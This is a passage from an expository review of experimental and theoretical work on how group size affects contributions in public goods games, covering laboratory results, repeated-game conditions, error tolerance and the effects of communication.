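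Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes*, found no such effect with 820 people from the same labour market. With m at 0.4, players contributed 68 per cent of their tokens in groups of 4, 70 per cent in groups of 20 and 66 per cent in groups of 40. Their small groups contributed far more than Barcelo and Capraro's, which left less room for contributions to rise. The stakes were also tiny, since a player's 20 tokens gave a 1 per cent chance of winning two dollars, worth two cents on average.

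### More players, same multiplier

Isaac and Walker's experiment also allows a comparison at a fixed multiplier, because 4 × 0.75 and 10 × 0.3 both equal 3. A token costs its contributor a net 0.25 in the group of four and 0.7 in the group of ten. The larger groups contributed clearly less when m fell as group size rose.

An experiment with 560 students at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou compared groups of four with groups of forty, holding either m or the multiplier fixed. Groups of four with m at 0.4 contributed 27 per cent of their tokens over ten rounds. Groups of forty contributed 55 per cent with m still at 0.4, and 15 per cent with m at 0.04, which keeps the multiplier at 1.6. Players in these sessions had not yet been able to punish each other. In other sessions, ten rounds with punishment came first, and contributions in the ten rounds without it were 44 per cent in groups of four,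 41 per cent in groups of forty with the same m, and 9 per cent in groups of forty with the same multiplier. Larger groups therefore contributed less at a fixed multiplier in both orders, but contributed more at a fixed m only when the rounds without punishment came first. Each figure for groups of forty is based on three groups.

Wu and colleagues also ran groups with the multiplier fixed at 1.6. Contributions were 68 per cent in groups of 4, 55 per cent in groups of 20 and 64 per cent in groups of 40. Only the groups of 20 contributed reliably less than the groups of 4. This is odd because a player in a group of 40 loses more on each token contributed than a player in a group of 20. They suspect that selfish people were more likely to abandon the survey in groups of 40, so that the people who remained were unusually generous, but they had no data on those who left.

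Their follow-up had 1,132 participants, who could contribute either all 20 tokens or none. In groups of 4, 77 per cent contributed, compared with 69 per cent in groups of 20 and 73 per cent in groups of 40. But these figures include players who knew that others might punish them or pick them as a partner later. Among the anonymous players, contribution rates in groups of 20 and 40 did not differ detectably from those in groups of 4. The repeated games in Hangzhou are therefore better evidence than these one-shot games that contributions drop in larger groups when the multiplier is fixed.

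Barcelo and Capraro used a different game, in which the total benefit stayed the same as the group grew. A player could give up 10 cents to produce 30 cents, which the other players split among themselves. In pairs, 41 per cent of players did so. In groups of eleven, where each of the others received 3 cents, only 26 per cent did. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the evidence is not overwhelming, with about 75 people in each condition. The comparison is also between a group and a pair, where a gift goes to one identifiable partner.

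### Four connected laboratories

Weimann and colleagues wanted large groups under ordinary laboratory conditions, with cash payments and everyone deciding at the same time. They connected the laboratories of four German universities (Bonn, Duisburg-Essen, Göttingen and Magdeburg) over the internet. When players arrived, they could see the other rooms on a silent video link and check that the other players were real. Each player received 120 euro cents a round for ten rounds and stayed in the same group throughout. Players earned about 15 euros on average for 90 minutes.

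To check whether linking laboratories changed behaviour, Weimann and colleagues ran some groups of eight with two members in each laboratory and others with all eight in one. Contributions averaged 27 per cent in the linked groups and 26 per cent in the local groups.

Weimann and colleagues then ran groups of 60 and 100 with m at 0.02 and 0.04. They took Olson's argument to imply that such groups would contribute almost nothing. After this first series, they proposed the MPCR distance, m − 1/N, to explain the results and ran eight more treatments to test it. The two series had 5,160 participants, with eight groups in each treatment. The table lists all thirteen treatments in order of distance, with contributions as a percentage of the endowment.

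| Players | m | Multiplier | MPCR distance | Round 1 | Round 10 | All ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 0.003 | 26.3 | 2.8 | 11.1 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 1.2 | 0.007 | 26.4 | 4.0 | 10.3 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 1.2 | 0.010 | 25.3 | 4.5 | 12.0 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 0.010 | 32.1 | 3.7 | 13.4 |
| 40 | 0.04 | 1.6 | 0.015 | 34.8 | 5.2 | 15.5 |
| 60 | 0.04 | 2.4 | 0.023 | 35.6 | 7.5 | 20.2 |
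| 30 | 0.06 | 1.8 | 0.027 | 40.4 | 4.9 | 19.5 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.030 | 39.1 | 7.7 | 22.8 |
| 40 | 0.06 | 2.4 | 0.035 | 35.6 | 7.1 | 19.0 |
| 60 | 0.06 | 3.6 | 0.043 | 40.4 | 10.3 | 26.0 |
| 30 | 0.12 | 3.6 | 0.087 | 37.4 | 14.8 | 25.6 |
| 40 | 0.12 | 4.8 | 0.095 | 41.9 | 18.3 | 30.6 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.125 | 41.8 | 12.6 | 26.9 |

Weimann and colleagues conclude that large groups with a very low m can provide a public good in the same way as small groups with a high one. Their main evidence is that groups of 100 with an m of 0.04 contributed 22.8 per cent, not significantly less than the 26.9 per cent in groups of eight. But the groups of 100 had a multiplier of 4, twice that of the groups of eight, so they had more to gain. When both had a multiplier of 2, groups of 100 contributed 13.4 per cent, half as much as groups of eight. In the last round they contributed only 3.7 per cent,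 against 12.6 per cent in the smaller groups. This is much closer to what Olson expected, although even these groups of 100 contributed 32 per cent in the first round, in a game where each contributed euro cost the player 98 cents.

With m fixed, going from 60 to 100 players raised average contributions by between two and three points. Doubling m from 0.02 to 0.04 raised them by about nine points at both sizes, though it reduced the cost of contributing a euro only from 98 to 96 cents. Players evidently weren't responding only to their private cost, since that hardly changed while the gain to the group doubled.

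The distance accounts for much of this. Groups of 20 with m at 0.06 and groups of 100 with m at 0.02 have the same distance, 0.010, and contributed 12.0 and 13.4 per cent. Across the whole table, contributions almost always rise with distance, steeply at first and hardly at all above about 0.04. Weimann and colleagues compared fifteen regression models in twelve specifications. A model with the distance and its square fitted best in eight, and models based on the share of members who must contribute to break even fitted best in two.

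This is reasonable support for a conjecture that its inventors stated before they ran the second series. One weakness is that the multiplier does about as well as the distance once the groups of eight are set aside. Among the 66 pairs formed by the other twelve treatments, the distance predicts the wrong order of average contributions in six and the multiplier in five. The case for the distance over the multiplier therefore depends heavily on a single small-group treatment.

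The other weakness is the shape of the fitted curve. In the regression on group averages, predicted contributions peak at a distance of about 0.09 and then fall, reaching zero at about 0.2. But in Nottingham, groups of four with m at 0.75, a distance of 0.5, contributed 65 per cent. The curve therefore applies only to the range of distances in the table.

### One hundred against one thousand

Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues (2019), in *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games*, ran what was then the largest public goods game, with about 1,000 people sharing one pool, and the same game with about 100 people for comparison. Spanish volunteers played on their phones or computers and made one decision a day for 14 days. Each day they had 10 points and could contribute 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. The multiplier was 10 in both groups, so the return to each player per point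 contributed (m) was 0.1 in the group of 100 and 0.01 in the group of 1,000. A player therefore lost 0.9 points on each point contributed in the smaller group and 0.99 in the larger one. After each round, players saw the average contribution.

Contributions in the two groups were indistinguishable. In both, they began near half the endowment, rose slightly for two or three days, and then declined more slowly than they usually do in laboratory groups.

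Judging by the MPCR distance, the group of 1,000 should have contributed much less than the group of 100, because its distance was 0.009 rather than 0.09. In the German laboratories, contributions averaged between 26 and 31 per cent in treatments with distances near 0.09, and 12 or 13 per cent in those near 0.01. Weimann and colleagues suspected that the distance matters less once the multiplier passes 2, and the multiplier here was far higher. But their groups of 100 contributed much more when the multiplier went from 2 to 4, so the effect of the distance hadn't faded by then.

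The main limitation is that Pereda and colleagues ran only one group of each size. They also drew random samples of 100 people from the group of 1,000, and these followed the same path as the real group of 100. But the samples are not independent groups, because everyone in them had seen the same averages. Large groups do vary less than small ones. In the German experiments, the standard deviation between groups was two or three percentage points for groups of 100 and eleven for groups of eight. If that holds for online groups, comparing one group of each size would probably reveal a halving of contributions but could easily miss a difference of a few points.

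Of roughly 1,500 volunteers across all six groups in the study, about 140 never made a first decision, and 1,159 finished. Players could miss two rounds, and the software usually repeated their previous choice when they did. Anyone who missed a third lost all payment and left the game. Dropouts jumped in the group of 1,000 in round six, when a public holiday coincided with a two-hour server failure. Those who left had contributed about as much as those who stayed, apart from three rounds in one group, so the dropouts probably didn't distort the comparison. The software's repeated choices may have slowed the decline in contributions a little. The decline may also have been slower because players knew only that the game would end within 20 days, so they had no known last round in which to stop contributing.

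Players received 5 euros for finishing and an average of 5 more from the game. They learned the exchange rate between points and euros only at the end.

### Showing the average or the distribution

With a thousand players, nobody can read a list of who gave what, so the experimenter has to summarise. Pereda and colleagues ran four more groups of about 100 people, again with a multiplier of 10, to test whether the type of summary matters. Two groups saw how many people had chosen each contribution level, and the other two also saw the average. Players in the first two groups could have worked out the average themselves.

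When players saw only the average contribution, most gave close to that amount. When they saw only the distribution, most gave either everything or nothing by the sixth round. With the distribution, average contributions were about the same or somewhat higher, and they kept rising for about eight rounds instead of three. Pereda and colleagues describe this as herding. A player who sees an average of 5 can follow that number, while one who sees that forty people gave 10 and forty gave nothing may well join one of the two groups.

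By one reading of the results, contributions in the two groups that saw both the average and the distribution clustered between 60 and 80 per cent of the endowment, but the two groups behaved differently. One ended up close to the groups that saw only the distribution, and the other was about midway between those and the groups that saw only the average. The share of players who always gave at least 80 per cent of their points was 18 per cent in one and 10 per cent in the other, compared with 21 and 15 per cent in the groups that saw only the distribution and 9 per cent in the groups that saw only the average. The split into two camps is the firmer result, because it appeared in both groups that saw only the distribution. Whether the distribution raises contributions overall is much less certain, because two groups with identical instructions differed as much as groups with different ones.

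Most players didn't follow the group closely under any summary. Over the 14 rounds, only about 37 per cent made choices that correlated with the group's average, and roughly half made choices that correlated with neither the average nor the most common choices. But a correlation over so few decisions is a crude test and would miss someone who reacted strongly to the group once.

### When returns level off

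Contributions to some public goods add nothing beyond a certain point, just as a hospital that needs 50 litres of blood gains nothing from receiving more. Capraro and Barcelo (2015) tested a game of this kind in *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II*. Each player could keep 10 cents or give it up to add 5 cents to everyone's payoff, but only the first ten contributors added anything. They tested twelve group sizes from 3 to 100, with about 100 people at each size and 1,195 in total.

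According to the fitted lines, the share of contributors rose by about 22 percentage points between groups of 3 and 15, then fell more slowly, by about 15 points between groups of 15 and 100. Capraro and Barcelo link this pattern to field studies in which middle-sized groups cooperate most.

A regression on group size and its square, a standard test for a hump, found nothing significant. Capraro and Barcelo then fitted two straight lines that met at a group size of 15 because contributions had peaked there. Choosing the break point after seeing the data makes it easier to find both a rise and a fall. Capraro and Barcelo also asked no comprehension questions. Still, one would expect a fall if people consider whether their 10 cents will do any good. In a group of 100, ten contributors are enough and an eleventh contribution is wasted, so a lower share of contributors in that group is not a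 failure.

Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019), in *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, tested for the same rise and then fall in contributions by having the same people play in groups of different sizes, from 40 down to 5, in eight sessions two weeks apart. Returns stopped growing at 10 contributors in one version and at 20 in the other. Players didn't learn any results until the end. Contributing became more common as groups grew, with no later fall, and the point at which returns stopped growing made no difference. The odds that a player contributed were about 1.8 times as high in groups of 40 as in groups of 5. About half the players never contributed and about a tenth always did, so the whole effect came from the remaining two-fifths.

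The order of the sessions undermines this result. Everyone played in the largest group first and the smallest last, so if people became less willing to contribute over the four months, the data would look the same. This is plausible, because in Burton-Chellew and Guérin's study, contributions also fell in groups that weren't shown results. Of the 200 people recruited, 163 turned up for the first session and only 107 made every decision. An internet failure also cut short the session with groups of 30. People who left early had contributed at similar rates to those who stayed, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of group size from the effect of time, as randomizing the order would have done.

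### Which disagreements remain

Some of these conflicts are only apparent. Isaac et al. and Barcelo and Capraro all write about the "pure" effect of group size but mean different things. Isaac et al. mean the effect of adding players while m stays fixed, and their larger groups did at least as well as the small ones. Barcelo and Capraro mean the effect of adding players while the cost and the total benefit of cooperating stay fixed, and their larger groups did worse. These findings are compatible with each other and with Weimann and colleagues' claim that groups of 100 match groups of eight, which is true of a group of 100 with twice the multiplier.

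Other results still conflict. With m at 0.3, contributions rose as groups grew from 10 to 100 in the experiments by Isaac et al. and Diederich and colleagues, but not in Li and colleagues'. The first two experiments ran over days and counted a missed round as a contribution of zero, while Li and colleagues' students played in one sitting. It isn't obvious why the slower format would favour large groups, since missed rounds only lower contributions. The grade-point scale could explain Isaac et al.'s result but not Diederich and colleagues'. With m at 0.75, larger groups contributed less in the Nottingham experiment and about the same in Isaac et al.'s.

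The fixed-multiplier results form a clearer pattern when the repeated games stand next to each other.

| Experiment | Players | Multiplier | Loss per token contributed | MPCR distance | Contributions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou, before punishment | 4 → 40 | 1.6 | 0.60 → 0.96 | 0.150 → 0.015 | 27 → 15 |
| Weimann and colleagues | 8 → 100 | 2.0 | 0.75 → 0.98 | 0.125 → 0.010 | 27 → 13 |
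| Weimann and colleagues | 20 → 60 | 1.2 | 0.94 → 0.98 | 0.010 → 0.003 | 12 → 11 |
| Weimann and colleagues | 40 → 60 | 2.4 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.035 → 0.023 | 19 → 20 |
| Weimann and colleagues | 30 → 60 | 3.6 | 0.88 → 0.94 | 0.087 → 0.043 | 26 → 26 |
| Pereda and colleagues | 100 → 1,000 | 10 | 0.90 → 0.99 | 0.090 → 0.009 | no detectable change |

Contributions roughly halve when a group grows from four or eight members to forty or a hundred, but they barely change when a group of 20 or more grows further. The distance falls about tenfold in the first two rows and in the last, so it can't explain why contributions dropped in Hangzhou and Germany but not among the Spanish volunteers. The loss per token can explain this, because it rises a lot when a small group grows but can rise very little when a large one does.

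Loss per token doesn't explain contributions on its own either, since doubling the multiplier in groups of 100 barely changed the loss but raised contributions by nine percentage points. Most results in the table are consistent with players weighing the private loss against the multiplier. The groups of 100 in Germany are a partial exception. With a multiplier of 2 they contributed 13 per cent, while groups of 30 with a multiplier of 1.8 contributed 20 per cent and lost only slightly less on each token. If group size itself also lowers contributions between 30 and 100, a single group of 1,000 with a multiplier of 10 is a poor test of that effect, because most real goods that a thousand people share return far less than ten times what they pay in.

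## Why reciprocity is harder in large groups

In the repeated games in Hangzhou and Germany, groups of forty or a hundred contributed about half as much as groups of four or eight with the same multiplier. Those games lasted ten rounds, but many real groups have no fixed last round. Even selfish members of such groups have a reason to contribute, because if they stop, the others may stop too. David Hume thought this kind of reciprocity worked only on a small scale. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, since each sees that the project will end if he doesn't do his part, but that a thousand people could never manage it. Game theory supports his conclusion in many cases.

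### What withholding does to the others

In the basic game, players can respond to a free rider only by contributing less. This works well between two players. With 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, m is 0.8, so a player who withholds everything reduces the partner's payoff by 16 tokens and hurts nobody else. In a group of four, m is 0.4, so the free rider loses 8 tokens and so does each of the two other contributors. In a group of forty with the same multiplier, the free rider loses 0.8 of a token, while the 38 other contributors lose 30.4 between them.

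A player who withholds contributions in response to a free rider also saves money, so players who see only the total can't tell that player from a second free rider.

Pairs also recover more easily from mistakes. If each player copies the other's last move and one accidentally fails to contribute, they take turns withholding until one contributes anyway, and then both contribute again. In a group of three or more where each player contributes only after a round in which all the others did, one failure makes the others withhold in the next round, and nobody contributes in the round after that. A single forgiving player can't restart contributions, because everyone else still sees somebody withholding.

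### How patient the players must be

The harshest threat players can make is to stop contributing for good once anyone fails to contribute. Whether this deters a selfish player depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of a token in the next round. If players value later tokens as much as present ones, δ is the chance that another round follows, and the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average.

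For each token of endowment, full contribution earns a player mN − 1 more per round than no contribution does. Over the whole game this is worth (mN − 1)/(1 − δ). A player who withholds in the first round still collects m from each of the N − 1 tokens that the others pay in, but gets nothing extra after that. Contributing is therefore at least as good if

(mN − 1)/(1 − δ) ≥ (N − 1)m

which rearranges to

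δ ≥ (1 − m)/((N − 1)m)

Choi and Huhh (2021), in *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game*, derive the same condition in different symbols.

In the group of four, a player who withholds 20 tokens gains 12 once and then loses 12 in every later round, so sustaining full contribution requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.5. With forty players and the same multiplier r, the single gain is 19.2 tokens and the later loss is still 12 a round, so δ must be at least 0.62. With a thousand players, the gain is almost 20 tokens, but the required δ is still about 0.62 and can never exceed 1/r, which is 0.625 here. If the marginal per-capita return m stays at 0.4 instead, the required δ falls to 0.04 in the group of forty, because each player earns much more from full contribution.

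A thousand selfish players would thus need a game that lasts 2.7 rounds on average, compared with 2 rounds for four players, which is hardly an obstacle. They also need little information. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, point out that if nobody makes mistakes, it is enough in a game like this for everyone to learn after each round whether anybody defected, however large the group is.

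### One mistake in a hundred

People who mean to contribute sometimes fail to, because they miss a deadline, press the wrong key or run short of money. Suppose that each player fails in this way 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a round passes without a failure is then 0.99^N for N players, which is 96 per cent for 4 players, 37 per cent for 100 and about 0.004 per cent for 1,000. If a thousand people have agreed to stop contributing for good after the first failure, they will almost certainly stop after the first round.

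The risk of an accidental breakdown also weakens the reason to contribute beforehand. Choi and Huhh's version of the condition replaces δ with 0.99^N × δ. This raises the required δ only from 0.5 to 0.52 for the group of four, but from 0.62 to 0.92 for the group of forty. With a multiplier of 1.6 and more than 48 players, the condition can't be met, however patient the players are.

An error rate of 1 per cent may be too low when players have to remember what others did. *Reciprocity*, a review of the psychology of returning favours, cites laboratory experiments in which people who tried to keep track of ten partners over several rounds were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time.

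Some failures to contribute are deliberate. If groups form at random from a population in which 23 per cent are free riders, as Fischbacher and Gächter found, about 35 per cent of groups of four contain no free riders, but only about 0.003 per cent of groups of forty do.

A large group can tolerate a few failures to contribute so that accidents don't end cooperation, but this weakens each player's incentive to contribute. A thousand players with a 1 per cent error rate should expect ten accidental failures a round, so they might agree to stop cooperating only if more than 20 people fail to contribute. A player who deliberately withholds then ends cooperation only if exactly 20 others fail in the same round, which happens about once in 560 rounds. In every other round, his choice doesn't affect whether the group continues.

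### Boyd and Richerson's argument

In 1988, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study how cooperation evolves, built an influential argument around this trade-off. In their model, as Choi and Huhh restate it, a large population splits at random into groups that play the game repeatedly, and strategies that earn more become more common. A conditional cooperator contributes in the first round, and after that only if at least k of the other members contributed in the previous round. Even if players never make mistakes, only the strictest version, which requires all the others to have contributed, keeps free riders out. If conditional cooperators tolerate even one free rider, he shares in the pool every round without contributing and earns more than they do, so free riding spreads.

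But strict reciprocators do badly unless nearly everybody is one. A strict reciprocator loses 1 − m on each token in the first round, and recovers the loss only if all N − 1 others turn out to be reciprocators too. If a fraction p of the population are strict reciprocators and the rest always free ride, reciprocators earn at least as much as free riders when

p^(N−1) × (r − 1) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 − m

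With a multiplier of 1.6 and games that last ten rounds on average, reciprocators can spread only if they make up at least about 4 per cent of the population when people interact in pairs, 48 per cent in groups of four, 96 per cent in groups of forty and 99.8 per cent in groups of a thousand. A few reciprocators who appear by chance can therefore establish themselves in pairs, but almost never in large groups. Many anthropologists have concluded from this that reciprocity alone can't explain cooperation among more than about ten people unless they are close relatives.

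### Can mistakes help?

Choi and Huhh accept the model but argue that mistakes can also stabilise cooperation. Without mistakes, strict and tolerant cooperators behave identically until a free rider appears, so tolerant ones can become common by chance, leaving the population open to free riders. But when one member fails to contribute by mistake, the strict players stop contributing while a tolerant one continues at a loss. Mistakes also protect groups that are already tolerant, because accidental failures count towards the number that members will tolerate, and a free rider will sometimes push the group past that limit. Choi and Huhh prove that each level of tolerance can resist invasion if the error rate lies within a certain range and the game is likely enough to continue.

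The likelihood that counts as "enough" depends heavily on group size. The table applies their condition for keeping out free riders to a multiplier of 1.6 and an error rate of 1 per cent. For each size, it uses the allowance that requires the least patience.

| Players | Average game length needed without errors (rounds) | Chance that a round has no error (%) | Failures to allow per round | Average game length needed with errors (rounds) |
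|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 96 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 40 | 2.6 | 67 | 1 | 11 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 37 | 2 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 0.004 | 26 | over 3 million |

So the reply works well for a group of forty and perhaps for a hundred. In a group of a thousand, only ten failures are likely, but the allowance has to be 26. With a lower allowance, accidents would end cooperation so soon that players would have too little future cooperation to protect. With an allowance of 26, a given player's free riding determines whether cooperation ends in only about one round in 100,000.

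This assumes that the multiplier stays at 1.6. If m stayed at 0.4 instead, with an allowance of 20 tokens, full contribution in a group of a thousand would earn each player 7,980 tokens more per round than no contribution. A one-in-560 chance of losing one such round would then cost a player about 14 tokens on average, more than the 12 saved by withholding. Sustaining reciprocity in a very large group with errors is therefore a serious problem mainly when the benefit to each member doesn't grow with group size.

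Sugaya and Wolitzky reach a similar conclusion for repeated games in general. They assume that each player's action goes wrong independently with at least some fixed probability, and that no player's payoff can vary by more than a fixed amount, which rules out a constant m. If everyone gains and loses together, so that the only threat is a general collapse, the patience needed for cooperation grows exponentially with the number of players. To avoid this, the amount that players learn each round about who did what must grow roughly in proportion to the group. The information in a list of what each player did can grow this fast, but the information in a single total can't. Their example is Quebec's federation of maple syrup producers, which monitors the sales of each of its more than 7,000 members so that it can penalise an offender instead of starting a price war.

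Other replies change what players can do or remember. *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"* lets players contribute any amount, instead of all or nothing, and match the others by degrees. Such reciprocators can take over from a much wider range of starting populations, particularly when m is high. But they can realistically invade a population made up entirely of free riders only when m is close to its upper limit, so the paper concludes that matching by degrees makes reciprocity easier in large groups only in unusual circumstances. *Seven rules to avoid the tragedy of the commons* (2018) proves that players must remember at least as many past rounds as the group has members if their strategy is to recover from errors and never leave them earning less than any other player. That is feasible for three or four people, but a group of a thousand would need a record of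 the last thousand rounds.

### A model in which more members help at first

More members can also make reciprocity easier, because there are more people to rely on. In *A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods*, Wang and Zudenkova (2014) model groups whose members can't always contribute. For example, an internet user may have no file to share, or a programmer may not know how to fix a bug. In each period, each member can contribute with probability q, and only that member knows whether they can. One contribution is enough to provide the good for everybody. Members see only whether someone provided it. If nobody did, they all stop contributing for a number of periods, or permanently.

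In one example, each member of a file-sharing group has a useful file 20 per cent of the time. Sharing costs the owner 2 and gives 10 to each member who doesn't have the file. The owner gains nothing directly, so in a single period nobody shares. When the game repeats, the owner has a reason to share, because he will want other people's files later and won't get them if the group has stopped sharing.

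Adding members affects this reason to share in two ways. Somebody else is more likely to have the file and share it, so an owner who keeps quiet is less likely to trigger the punishment. But membership is also worth more, since a larger group more often has what a member lacks. Wang and Zudenkova prove that the second effect is stronger in small groups and the first in large ones when the cost of contributing lies within a certain range. If the cost is lower, larger groups always do worse, and if it is higher, no group can sustain cooperation.

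In the file-sharing example, when members can punish only by stopping sharing for good, a group of two can't sustain sharing however patient its members are, because each is too unlikely to have something for the other. A group of three needs a δ of at least 0.78, and a group of five, which is close to the ideal size, needs only 0.64. The requirement then rises to 0.75 for ten members, 0.96 for twenty and 0.9995, or almost perfect patience, for forty.

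Unusually, every able member contributes in this model, although one contribution would be enough. Wang and Zudenkova also consider a version in which members get the chance to contribute in random order until someone does. Cooperation is easier to sustain in this version, but under mild assumptions group size still has the same two effects.

They say their result is somewhat in line with the experiments by Isaac et al., but the match is poor, because the large groups in those experiments did at least as well as the small ones. The students in them could also always contribute, so they didn't need others to cover for them. Small online communities that share files or fix software would be a better test of the model.

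### Do people match others less in a larger group?

The theories above are mostly about selfish players who contribute because they fear the consequences of stopping. Conditional cooperators contribute when others do, even without such a threat. If they matched others less closely in larger groups, that could also explain lower contributions.

In *Conditional cooperation and group size*, Li and Noussair (2025) tested this with 66 students at the University of Arizona. Each student made decisions for groups of two, four and eight, with 20 points to spend and m at 0.7. They filled in contribution tables like Fischbacher and Gächter's, and separately chose how much to contribute without knowing what the others would do. They saw no results until the end.

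Students' willingness to match others' contributions hardly changed with group size. Conditional cooperators made up 45 per cent of the students in pairs and 48 per cent in groups of four and eight. When the others' average contribution rose by one point, students who were conditional cooperators at every size gave 0.76 points more in pairs, 0.78 in groups of four and 0.80 in groups of eight. The share of free riders fell from 26 per cent in pairs to 17 per cent in groups of eight, though the mix of types did not differ significantly between sizes.

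The amount students gave without knowing the others' choices rose from 4.9 points in pairs to 6.8 in groups of four and 7.2 in groups of eight. Since the students' matching rules were so similar across group sizes, Li and Noussair infer that students expected others to be more generous in larger groups, though they didn't ask the students directly what they expected.

This is evidence against the idea that people stop caring what others do once a group has more than a few members. But groups of eight are still small, and because m stayed at 0.7, the multiplier rose with group size, from 1.4 to 5.6. The students may have expected more generosity because generosity did more good. The experiment does not show what people expect when the multiplier is fixed.

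Matching an average also differs from keeping track of individuals. In *A neurocognitive mechanism for increased cooperation during group formation*, participants played a prisoner's dilemma with one member of their group at a time as the group grew and shrank. They repeated their partner's previous choice in 70 per cent of trials, but slightly less often when the group was larger. Overall cooperation still rose slightly with group size.

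Players who are willing to match others' contributions won't cooperate if they doubt that the others will, and this doubt reduces cooperation more in a large group. In Boyd and Richerson's condition, p is the share of reciprocators in the population, but it can also stand for one player's belief about how likely any given member is to be a reciprocator. A player in a group of forty who thinks each of the others is 90 per cent likely to cooperate would put the chance that all of them will at only 1.6 per cent.

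In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) isolated this effect by choosing payoffs that kept the minimum δ the same at every group size. In their game, a player's earnings depended on the share of the others who cooperated, and players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment. Each game ended at a random time, after a minute on average. The group sizes were 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9, and everyone played 21 games in groups of changing size and membership.

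Players cooperated 57 per cent of the time in pairs but only 13 per cent in groups of nine. With experience, pairs and groups of three cooperated much more. Groups of four or more did not, and these larger groups almost never reached full cooperation. Since patience can't explain the difference, Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute it to doubt about whether the others will reciprocate. With the simplest payoffs, if everyone else either strictly reciprocates or always defects, a selfish player in a pair should cooperate when the partner has at least a 0.2 per cent chance of being a reciprocator. In a group of nine, each of the others must have about a 45 per cent chance of being one.

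In a second set of sessions, players had a slider that let them cooperate partially. Cooperation fell sharply, and even pairs cooperated far less than they had when they could only cooperate or defect. This is surprising because matching by degrees helps in the evolutionary model, and a slider could let players begin cautiously and build up trust.

Communication can remove players' doubt about whether others will cooperate, without changing the payoffs. In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2025) found that this doubt helped predict when cooperation would fail in indefinitely repeated dilemmas with two, four and ten players. It no longer did when players could communicate before choosing.

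## Talk in the whole group and talk among neighbours

Messages can help selfish players when a game has no fixed last round, because contributing then pays them as long as the others contribute too. In a game with a known last round, non-binding talk should be useless. Suppose four players have 20 tokens each, m is 0.4, and one player says "I'll put in 20". A listener who cares only about money still earns the most by contributing nothing. The speaker gets back 0.4 of every token he persuades someone else to contribute, so he has the same reason to say it whether or not he means it. The listeners can work this out, so they ignore him. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium because players exchange messages but learn nothing from them.

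Bochet and Putterman (2004), in *Not Just Babble*, point out that talk can change the outcome only under one of two conditions. Either somebody outside the game may punish people who break an agreement, as a court does with contracts, or some players may care about something besides money, or suspect that others do. The second condition is plausible because more than half of the students Fischbacher and Gächter studied were conditional cooperators. These players want to know what the others will do, and they may learn it from messages. Selfish players then have a reason to contribute for a few rounds, so that the conditional cooperators keep contributing.

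Experiments have contradicted the babbling argument since the late 1950s. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 estimates of how communication affects cooperation and found that it raised average cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations (d = 1.01). If contributions followed a bell curve, the average person in a group that talked would give more than 84 per cent of the people in groups that didn't. Face-to-face discussion had a much stronger effect (d = 1.21) than written messages (d = 0.46). Whether people talked before or during a repeated game made no detectable difference.

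Balliet also found that communication helped more in larger groups than in smaller ones. Most social dilemma experiments use ten people or fewer, so "larger" probably means something like eight people instead of two, and the finding may not hold for groups of hundreds. Balliet was also comparing different experiments, which may have differed in their payoffs as well as their group size. In *Institutions and cooperation*, a later meta-analysis of six decades of experiments with 229,528 participants, communication and sanctions raised cooperation more than the other features of the games did. Evidence for an effect of group size itself was inconsistent.

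### Conversation, chat and bare numbers

Bochet, Page and Putterman (2002), in *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments*, compared several kinds of communication in the same linear public goods game. Students at Brown University played ten rounds in groups of four, with 10 experimental dollars a round and m at 0.4. Some groups couldn't communicate. Others met in a corner of the room for five minutes before the first round and then went back to their seats. A third set used an online chat room before rounds 1, 4 and 7, without learning who was in their group. In the last set, players could type only numbers. Before every round, each player entered a possible contribution, saw what the others had entered, and could change the number until time ran out. No group was allowed to make threats or offer side payments.

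The table gives average contributions out of 10.

| | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 6 | Round 7 | Round 10 | All ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 6.29 | 6.79 | 5.65 | 4.81 | 4.54 | 1.94 | 4.75 |
| Face to face, once | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7.81 | 9.62 |
| Chat, three times | 9.33 | 7.75 | 9.42 | 6.92 | 9.00 | 5.21 | 8.14 |
| Numbers only, every round | 6.57 | 6.07 | 4.84 | 4.82 | 3.98 | 1.95 | 4.68 |

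One conversation kept contributions close to the maximum for nine rounds. The tenth and last round is a better test, because selfish players who were only pretending to cooperate no longer have a reason to. Of the 32 students who had met in person, 25 still contributed everything.

Contributions in the chat groups fell just before each new chat and recovered after it. Bochet and colleagues suspect that some players held back their money on purpose, knowing they would soon have a chance to repair the damage. One player cut their contribution from 10 to 0 just before a chat, then begged the others to believe it was a typing error. Groups often forgave such players, and contributions went back up.

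Chat did somewhat worse than conversation, but the difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.065) and disappears if one very uncooperative chat group is left out. The chat groups also talked three times instead of once, so the experiment doesn't show how a single chat would have compared. In an earlier German experiment, Brosig, Ockenfels and Weimann found that a video conference worked as well as a meeting, while a voice link was only slightly better than silence. They concluded that people need to see each other's faces. The Brown results count against this, because the students chatted without seeing faces or hearing voices in their chat rooms. But they all sat in one room, so they could see that their partners were real people.

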